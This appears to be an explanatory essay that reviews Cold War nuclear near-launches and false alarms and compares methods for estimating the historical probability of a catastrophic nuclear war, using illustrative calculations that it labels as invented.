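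RAND's conclusion sometimes reassures people for the wrong reason. A forecaster estimating a base rate of human extinction can fairly treat fission as a technology that probably lacked the capacity to cause it. But premise 3 of the original argument concerned the death of a tenth of humanity, and a nuclear war could kill several billion people without contradicting RAND's findings.

### Zero or a fraction

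The simplest score for fission is 0, because the catastrophe has not happened. This score treats fission the same way as the 24 technologies on the economists' list, and it doesn't depend on any theory about the effects of soot. But it also gives fission the same score as the railway, which could not have caused such a catastrophe no matter how it was used.

The alternative is some fraction between 0 and 1, because a catastrophe might have happened. Nuclear winter can't supply that fraction by itself, since weapons that stay in their silos burn no cities. The forecaster needs two probabilities:

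P(catastrophe) = P(nuclear war) × P(a tenth of humanity dies, if there is a war)

The research on soot and harvests helps estimate only the probability that a nuclear war would cause a catastrophe, which varies a great deal with the war. It would be close to zero for a single detonation, and much higher for an all-out exchange in the 1980s, when there were over five times as many warheads as now. The probability of war itself has to be estimated from the history of the Cold War, including its near-launches. A forecaster who scores fission this way also has to ask what biotechnology and the other entries might have done, so that the same rule applies to every technology.

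## What happened in the Cold War near-launches

Before a state launches nuclear weapons, someone has to detect an attack or believe one has begun. Officers then judge whether the evidence is good, a person with authority gives the order, and crews carry it out. Each near-launch went partway through these steps, and people mostly argue about how far.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast can take less than ten minutes. A leader who waits for the missiles to land may lose the weapons and command posts needed to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore built networks of satellites and radars to warn of an attack, and by the late 1970s American war plans included an option to launch while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. With that option, a false warning could in principle start a nuclear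 war.

### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Four Soviet submarines were already on their way to the island. The American sailors hunting them did not know that each carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans dropped practice depth charges, explosives the size of hand grenades, to signal the submarines to surface. On 27 October, hours after a Soviet crew had shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, the Americans closed in on one of the submarines, B-59.

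Orlov, who led the group that intercepted American radio traffic, describes the hunt from inside the submarine in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was between 45 and 60°C, and men were fainting in the foul air. The explosions felt like a sledgehammer striking a metal barrel with the crew inside it. After about four hours, there was a stronger explosion. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, and he shouted that maybe "the war has already started up there". He ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to ready it. Then he consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface.

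Other veterans place the worst moment later that night, when B-59 was on the surface charging its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives the account of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. American ships and aircraft surrounded B-59, and Savitsky thought they were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. In this account, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

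Both episodes may have happened. Peace News, a British anti-war newspaper, summarises *Nuclear Folly* by the historian Serhii Plokhy, which draws on two more crew members, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov. They recalled that Savitsky called for the torpedo under water, changed his mind, and called for it again on the surface. In this account, the crew had begun to prepare it when Arkhipov shouted down to stop them, which conflicts with the claim that the order went no further than the stairway.

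Arkhipov's only known public account is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* omits his own part and mentions nuclear weapons only in quoting a newspaper headline that offended him. He recalled that an aircraft's searchlights dazzled Savitsky so badly that he could not give orders. By the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. But Arkhipov added that a captain might have dived by instinct after the first burst, and that nobody under water would then have wondered where the pilot had been aiming.

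The sources disagree about who had to approve a nuclear launch. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive says that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) compares two books based on veterans' memories with US Navy records. According to one book, only the Soviet defence minister could authorise the nuclear torpedo. In the other, an admiral tells the captains to use it if the Americans attack, but the book's author imagined the dialogue. The National Security Archive (2012) also reports spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the submarine. Savitsky couldn't contact Moscow, so a rule requiring Moscow's permission would have prevented a launch only if he and his officers had chosen to obey it.

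An order to prepare the torpedo also did not mean that the captain had decided to fire it. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes a similar scene on another of the submarines, B-130. Captain Nikolai Shumkov had his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer. The officer in charge of the warhead told him he could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates he had no intention of using it, "because we would go up with it if we did."

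Burr and Blanton think the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons if Savitsky had fired, since its aircraft carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. A wider war would still have needed decisions by Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who were both trying to avoid one. Orlov thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate shot, because exhausted men were handling weapons in terrible conditions.

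The hunt for B-59 is well documented, but the evidence that its captain, Savitsky, ordered the torpedo prepared is poor. American deck logs record that destroyers dropped the charges and that B-59 surfaced that evening. No known document from 1962 mentions the order, including the report the submarine commanders drafted that December, and every account of it dates from more than thirty years later. In 2002 Burr and Blanton reported that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, though Ketov later said Savitsky had given it.

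Drent warns that the veterans sometimes embellished. One claimed that American Tracker aircraft machine-gunned the water behind the submarine, but Trackers carried no machine guns. Leonenko remembered gunfire from a different aircraft, a Neptune. An American signalman remembered the Neptune dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs, which dazzled men could have mistaken for an attack. The sources also disagree about whether Savitsky knew what the depth charges meant. Drent writes that Savitsky had received the American surfacing procedure from Moscow, while the Archive reports that the submarine commanders denied receiving it.

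Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at least once, because several men who served with him say so. No one knows how close the crew came to firing it. Orlov does not go as far as the popular story that Arkhipov alone refused consent. He describes a consultation and says Savitsky was able to control his own anger.

### The training tape

NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, tested its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. On 9 November 1979 the simulation appeared on the live warning screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado, and also at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), nobody could explain how the simulation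 had reached the live screens, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be repeated.

In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and Brown wrote that the officers there did not immediately recognise the attack as false. But the radars had detected no missiles, and officers at the other command posts, which received satellite and radar data directly, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The command posts held an emergency conference call and dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then NORAD had begun to scramble fighters, ten of which took off. The president's emergency command aircraft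 also took off, without the president.

The officers on duty never called a Missile Attack Conference, the next step, which brings in the president. If they had, he would have had to decide whether to retaliate, and crews would have had to receive his order and carry it out.

Some other accounts are more alarming than Brown's. The National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Kimball (2019), who directs the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a newspaper report that missile bases went on low-level alert. Brown's memo is the closest of these to the event, but it can't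 settle the matter alone because he was reassuring the president about a system for which he was responsible.

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's staff who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

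The Archive dated this call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits June better, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m., while newspapers put the November alarm in mid-morning. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him. If the story is roughly right, one of the president's closest advisers believed the attack was real and was ready to recommend retaliation, even though officers with better information already had reason to doubt it.

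The Soviet leadership read about the November alarm in the American press. Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the Carter administration replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, partly agreed with Brezhnev. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

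### The faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD staff could not see the mistake because their own screens did not show the outgoing messages.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation for the US Senate, describes a false alert on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's staff told his command post by telephone that they had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared,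 and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Then the screens showed land-based missiles, and screens at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Running the bombers' engines on the ground was also still far from starting a war, since the crews could shut them down, as they did, and nobody had asked the president for an order to attack. The two senators denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war.

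There was some confusion after the officers had recognised the mistake. To end the incident and assure everyone that there was no threat, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. But such a conference also starts precautions against an attack, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

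The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Odom wrote that day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that some bomber crews had started their engines again. The crews did this even though NORAD had spent three days looking for the source of the error.

This case has the best evidence of the five main cases. Hart and Goldwater reported within four months, their staff interviewed officers at the command posts, and the declassified White House memos are largely consistent with their report. Some doubt remains about the chip, because Brown told Carter that technicians could not make the circuit fail again in tests. Brown also warned Carter to expect another false alert some day, but thought the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step.

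Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks this was too optimistic. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have reacted much more strongly if the same false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since Soviet submarines had fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise on 15 March 1980, and one looked threatening enough to prompt a separate conference. If the chip had failed that day, the officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the numbers, because the satellites would have detected real launches.

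### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. These were false alarms caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker south of Moscow that received the data. Tensions were high that month because a Soviet pilot had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

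Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. He also admitted that he had been far from certain, and put the chances of a real attack at about even. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but they could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

Petrov controlled no weapons, although admirers often describe him as the man who could have started a nuclear war. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. If he had confirmed it, a launch would still have required the General Staff to believe him and the Soviet leadership to approve. The radars would probably have contradicted the satellites before the missiles were due to land. But waiting for the radars would have left the leaders only a few minutes to decide, and Yuri Andropov, the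 Soviet leader, was gravely ill.

This case rests on much thinner evidence than the American alarms. The story became public in the 1990s through Petrov and his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev. Russia has not released the bunker's logs or any record of what the General Staff heard that night.

Soviet engineers were then developing Perimeter, a system that could remove some of these human decisions. According to the National Security Archive, if officers lost contact with their leaders and atomic bombs were exploding, a few people in a bunker could launch rockets that transmitted the launch order to the missile silos. A false satellite warning alone would not have met those conditions.

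### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which officers rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. No equipment failed, and the danger, if there was one, was that Soviet leaders would mistake the exercise for preparations for a real attack. The KGB had been watching for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness during the exercise.

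The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence work, concluded in a secret 1990 report that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The government declassified the report in 2015. The board's members gave some credit to Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany who saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. But they thought his decision was more lucky than well informed, because he did not know how nervous Moscow might be.

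War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) presents the sceptical case. It points out that a declassified document does not prove that Soviet aircraft had live weapons on board and ready for use, though some readers had inferred from it that crews loaded the aircraft for nuclear war. The article relies partly on an American intelligence estimate from spring 1984, whose analysts argued that a government expecting war would have alerted much more than a few air units, and that Moscow "did not in fact think there was a possibility of a NATO attack."

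The limited alert is good evidence against an imminent war, but it isn't conclusive, because a frightened government might have first protected the aircraft near the border, which would have been among the first targets of a NATO attack. The analysts of 1984 and the board of 1990 both tried to infer what Soviet leaders thought from what Soviet forces did. No historian appears to have found a record of those leaders discussing a first strike that week. Even if they had feared an attack, they would still have had to alert their missile forces, decide to strike first and send the orders. The exercise ended on schedule, so nobody had to stop the episode.

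On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase that lets a Russian president authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the trackers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The alarm went further up the chain of command than the American ones of 1979 and 1980, but relations with Washington were friendly, so Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack.

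### Accidents with a single bomb

Most accidents with nuclear weapons should be counted separately from near-launches, though lists of nuclear scares often include them. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of the steps needed to detonate. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote eight years later that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

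In the Goldsboro accident, nobody thought the country was under attack or considered a launch. The danger was one explosion of nearly four megatons, which could have killed a great many people but far fewer than 800 million. The accident matters for a base rate of near-global catastrophe only if the explosion could have started a war.

Sagan describes how a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, close to one of the radars used to detect Soviet missiles. A nuclear explosion there would have destroyed the radar, and officers in Colorado could have mistaken the explosion for the start of an attack. An accident like that belongs in both counts.

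### Why the lists differ

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the most detailed of the main collections. He reconstructed accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces to test whether such organisations can be reliably safe, so he did not need to count them all. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons.

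*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Patricia Lewis and three colleagues for the London research institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons. It covers deliberate use as well as mistakes, so it includes crises such as the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. In 2018 Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett listed 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, as a first step towards estimating how likely such a war is. Their list is longer mainly because they used a looser criterion.

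The records of a single warning system can also give very different totals. Hart and Goldwater reported how many conferences of each kind American command posts held from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Type of conference | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 4 |
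| Missile Attack Conference | 0 |

Those eighteen months had 147 scares, four or none, depending on what counts as a scare. Two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences concerned the training tape and the first chip alarm. The other two concerned the Soviet submarine exercise and an old rocket body that a radar mistook for a missile as it fell out of orbit. The four don't include the alarm of 6 June 1980 because officers resolved it at a lower level, although bomber crews started their engines.

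Any list of near-launches is also limited to what governments and veterans have disclosed. Soviet submariners kept quiet about B-59 for more than thirty years. Brown mentioned the false alert of 28 May 1980 in a memo to Carter, but the public did not know about it until the National Security Archive published the memo in 2012. In October 1979, Odom took a call about a missile reportedly launched off the coast of Oregon and thought he might have only four or five minutes to live. The report was false, and the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* later added new records about it.

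Some incidents left no record to declassify because, before June 1980, NORAD did not track false messages caused by its own equipment. Its spokesmen could say only that such messages might occur two or three times a year. Most known false alarms are American, at least partly because the United States has released far more documents than the other nuclear states. Nobody outside the Chinese and Pakistani governments knows how many false alarms those countries have had.

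Secrecy keeps some incidents off the lists of near-launches, and retelling can duplicate or exaggerate others. A careless compiler could count Brzezinski's phone call twice because accounts give two different dates for it. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Gulf News reports that this put NORAD on its highest alert, while the National Security Archive says only that officers quickly understood the warning was false.

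### Safeguards or luck

Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, argues in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) that most of these incidents did not come close to a launch. He reviewed 37 episodes (25 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents) and concluded that human caution and effective safeguards are enough to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* that luck played a role in avoiding nuclear use. He counts a good outcome as lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control over the weapons, or if it came about even though control had failed. He argues that people who leave luck out of the history become too confident that leaders can manage the next nuclear crisis.

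The American false alarms mostly support Tertrais. In 1979 and 1980, warning screens showed attacks that the satellites and radars did not detect. The system was designed to allow this comparison, so catching the errors wasn't luck. But one obvious check was missing until after the June 1980 alarms. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. His superiors told him only afterwards that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

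B-59 fits Pelopidas's argument better. Kennedy approved the use of practice depth charges without knowing that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo, and Savitsky could not reach Moscow. If Ketov's account is right, Arkhipov had time to intervene partly because another man was stuck on the stairway.

Petrov's decision can support either the view that a safeguard worked or the view that luck prevented a false report. The Soviet military put an officer in the bunker to judge the satellite data, and he correctly judged the alarm to be false. But Petrov later said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. Another officer might have reported the attack as real, and there is no way to check how many would have.

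## Turning near-launches into a probability

To give fission a score between 0 and 1, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of nuclear war. The near-launches are evidence about that chance, and forecasters can use them in four ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Fission's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the wars that happened | A near-launch is no more evidence of danger than a quiet year | 0 |
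| Count every near-launch as a catastrophe | Every remaining safeguard would have failed | 1 |
| Give each near-launch an escalation probability and combine them | People can judge each chance, and the list is fairly complete | 0.085 with the invented values below |
| Model the chain from trigger to war | The model has the right steps, and people can estimate how often each one happens | Anything from almost 0 to nearly 0.5, from published models |

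### Counting wars or counting scares

Counting only wars avoids judgments about what might have happened, but it ignores most of the evidence. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman compares each year since 1955 to the toss of a coin that comes up heads if there is a nuclear war. He counts 66 tails in a row. That run alone proves little, since a risk of 1% a year would leave about an even chance of 66 years without a war. But Hellman thinks the 1962 coin teetered on its edge before landing tails, which suggests that heads is more likely than if every coin had fallen flat at once.

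Counting every near-launch as a catastrophe is much worse. It adds hundreds of millions of deaths that never occurred to the record, and it makes the result depend on who compiled the list. The Chatham House list would give 13 catastrophes and the list by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett would give 60, although one technology can add at most 1 to a count of technologies. A government that investigated its false alarms and published them would also look more dangerous than one that hid them.

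The method also conflicts with the fact that none of those 60 incidents led to war. If each had carried even a 10% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been less than 1 in 500. Unless the world was extraordinarily lucky, most of the incidents were far less dangerous than that.

### Giving each near-launch its own chance

An escalation probability is the chance that a near-launch would have led to nuclear war, judged from what either side knew when it began. This includes facts that only one side knew, such as the torpedo on board B-59, but not how the incident ended.

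The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Near-launch | Invented escalation probability | Chance of no war |
|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | 5% | 0.95 |
| Training tape, 1979 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Able Archer, 1983 | 1% | 0.99 |

To combine them, multiply the chances of no war and subtract the result from one:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.17

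So the chance that at least one of the five near-launches would have led to war is 17%. If half of such wars would have killed a tenth of humanity (the half is also an invented value), fission's score is 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.085.

An escalation probability is easier to estimate in parts. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that B-59's crew would have fired the torpedo, if the reports are correct, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Two officers are a tiny sample, and the evidence that Savitsky gave the order is poor. But a forecaster who accepted 25%, and gave a 40% chance that the explosion would have led to a nuclear war, would get the 10% in the table.

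Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change | Chance of war | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.085 |
| B-59 at 2% | 10% | 0.048 |
| B-59 at 30% | 35% | 0.18 |
| Faulty chip at 2% | 18% | 0.089 |
| 55 more incidents at 0.1% each | 21% | 0.11 |
| 55 more incidents at 1% each | 52% | 0.26 |
| One war in five passes the threshold, not one in two | 17% | 0.034 |

The most dangerous incident has a large effect on the score. Doubling one of the small values barely changes it, but many small values together matter. Adding 55 minor incidents, enough to match the longest list, raises the score by about a quarter if each gets 0.1% and triples it if each gets 1%. Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance by reading the history of a false alarm, so a long list makes the result less reliable.

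### When incidents share a cause

Multiplying the five chances is valid only if the incidents were independent, meaning that the outcome of one wouldn't help predict the outcomes of the others. That is doubtful, because several of them involved the same governments and often the same procedures.

If the five values are correct, though, shared causes can't change the total much. It must lie between 10%, the largest single value, and 18%, the sum of all five. It would be 10% if the smaller dangers arose only in circumstances in which B-59 would also have led to war.

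A mistake shared by all the values distorts the result more. If the forecaster has misjudged how cautious leaders were, for example, the values are all wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. The chance of war is under 4% if every value should be a fifth as large, and 32% if every value should be twice as large.

Shared causes also matter within a single incident. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if they are independent, but closer to one time in ten if the same crisis disables both. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes an example from the analyst Bruce Blair. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and any two of them could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis,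 the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one false reading from a satellite or radar could produce that high confidence.

The Cuban missile crisis shows why a forecaster should group related incidents. On the day of the B-59 hunt, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. The night before, a Soviet convoy moving a nuclear cruise missile towards the American base at Guantánamo had a fatal accident. Counting five such incidents separately, at 10% each, would give a 41% chance of war from one crisis. That may not be too high, since Kennedy reportedly put the odds between one in three and even. But it is safer to make one estimate for the whole crisis, because otherwise the estimate rises whenever historians find another incident.

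### Hellman's four steps

The chain method breaks the path to war into steps and estimates each one. Hellman used it in "Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence" (2008), and explains the calculation in a handout for students, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He considered only crises over Cuba:

yearly risk = triggers per year × P(crisis, if trigger) × P(nuclear use, if crisis) × P(full-scale war, if nuclear use)

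| Step | Input | Basis | Yearly chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a Cuban crisis | 3 in 50 years | History | 6% |
| It causes one | 1 in 3 | History | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement | 0.02–0.5% |

His three possible triggers were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis. The first two inputs therefore combine to give one crisis in 50 years, however many triggers are counted. Hellman later decided it was better to estimate the rate of crises directly.

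There is no such record for the other two inputs. For the chance of nuclear use, Hellman started from the opinions of participants in the crisis. Kennedy's odds were the highest. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they had not known about the Soviet submarines' nuclear torpedoes and had given little thought to the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops in Cuba might have used against an American invasion.

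This is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic. But Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either, so his figure is also a poor guide. If Bundy's 1% replaced the 10% at the bottom of Hellman's range, the lowest yearly risk would fall from 0.02% to 0.002%.

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every cause of war except a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. But two of his inputs are guesses, and if they are too high, the result may not be a lower bound. His range implies a 1% to 22% chance of full-scale war over 50 years.

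In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman gives a higher estimate of about 1% a year to the nearest power of ten, or between a third of a percent and 3%. He considers 10% too high because the world has survived 66 years of deterrence. He considers 0.1% too low because, at one major crisis every 66 years, a thousand years would include about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

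The case against an annual risk of 0.1% is weaker than it looks. Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like Cuba would escalate to full-scale war at more than 10%. If there is one such crisis in 66 years and the chance of escalation is 10%, the risk is about 0.15% a year. For such crises alone to produce a risk of 1% a year, each would need about a two in three chance of ending in war. Smaller crises and false alarms could account for the rest, but Hellman doesn't add up their risks. His range of a third of a percent to 3% a year implies a 20% to 87% chance of war over 66 years.

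### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of a narrower danger, a war between the United States and Russia that starts because one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. For example, a false alarm leads to war only if officers report it to the national leader and the leader decides to launch.

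For each kind of false alarm, the model multiplies its yearly rate by the chance of each further failure that war requires. Adding the results gives the rate of accidental wars, *x*. If the false alarms arrive at random, the chance of at least one war in *t* years is

1 − e^(−*xt*)

Time enters the model separately. If false alarms take *y* minutes on average to resolve, and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

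e^(−*w*/*y*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alarms take two minutes on average to resolve. With ten minutes to decide, fewer than 1% remain unresolved, but with four minutes, about 14% do. In the model, an unresolved ordinary alarm can lead to war only during a crisis, when one type of sensor is enough to suggest an attack. In calmer times, both satellites and radars must indicate one.

The team took its false-alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. In each of those years, NORAD held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences of the relevant kind and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. The team assumed that Russian systems worked roughly the same way. They set the yearly chance of a crisis between 0 and 6%, with 2% the most likely value, and the length of a crisis between 13 and 30 days. Because many inputs were uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times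 with different values.

| Assumption | Mean yearly chance | Median | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm can cause war at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the main version, about half the risk comes from crises, although they make up less than 1% of the time. The other half depends on whether a leader would believe a false alarm when relations were calm.

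The weakest input is the probability that a leader decides to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They assumed beforehand that, for failures that have never happened, every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. This is Laplace's rule again, which gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* chances to fail and no failures. With one case and no launch, that is one in three. This high figure depends much more on the starting assumption than on what Yeltsin did.

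The team also checked its results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war occurred. That record would be surprising only if the yearly risk were above about 8%, so it is consistent with this model and almost any other. Over those years, the median estimate implies a 28% chance of war, and the middle 90% of results range from under 1% to 93%. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to specific values.

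### How far to trust the estimates

Congress requested an independent review of such methods, and the National Academies published the first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, in 2023. The committee did not estimate the risk. It found that there is little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war, that the many possible routes to war depend on one another, and that estimates rely heavily on the judgement of experts, who have their own biases. It called the policy relevance of an overall estimate "unclear".

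The committee had more confidence in risk analysis for narrower questions, such as which of several measures would reduce a danger most. In Barrett and colleagues' model, for example, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time to decide. That comparison could be useful even if both figures were too high, but a base rate needs the overall figure to be accurate.

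Forecasters' estimates are lower. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, the median expert gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 4%. Spread over the remaining years, those figures are about 0.1% and 0.05% a year. In a survey the institute published in 2024, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

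If half of all nuclear wars would pass the threshold, the median from Barrett and colleagues implies about 0.45% a year, several times the tournament figures. But the forecasters were considering the future, while fission's score covers a past that includes the Cuban missile crisis. Their answers are also opinions that nobody can yet check against outcomes. They are a reason to doubt the highest model results, but they can't replace an estimate of the Cold War risk.

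### What a near miss shows

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but after about 20 minutes they found the problem and stopped the leak. One could take this as evidence that the plant was dangerous or that its operators could cope. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators there, and about half the reactor's core melted.

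Near-launches are ambiguous in the same way. Each one reveals a trigger that people may have overlooked, but it also records a test that the remaining safeguards passed. Laplace's rule shows how nearly these two effects can cancel out. Suppose there are *n* equally serious false alarms in *T* years and none leads to war. The estimated yearly risk is the rate of alarms multiplied by the chance that each causes a war:

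(*n* / *T*) × 1 / (*n* + 2)

Two alarms in 40 years give an estimate of 1.3% a year, ten give 2.1% and a hundred give 2.5%. Fifty times as many alarms only about double the estimate, because each alarm that passes without a launch is also evidence that the safeguards work. Barrett and colleagues found a similar effect in their model, where reducing false alarms reduced the risk less than proportionally.

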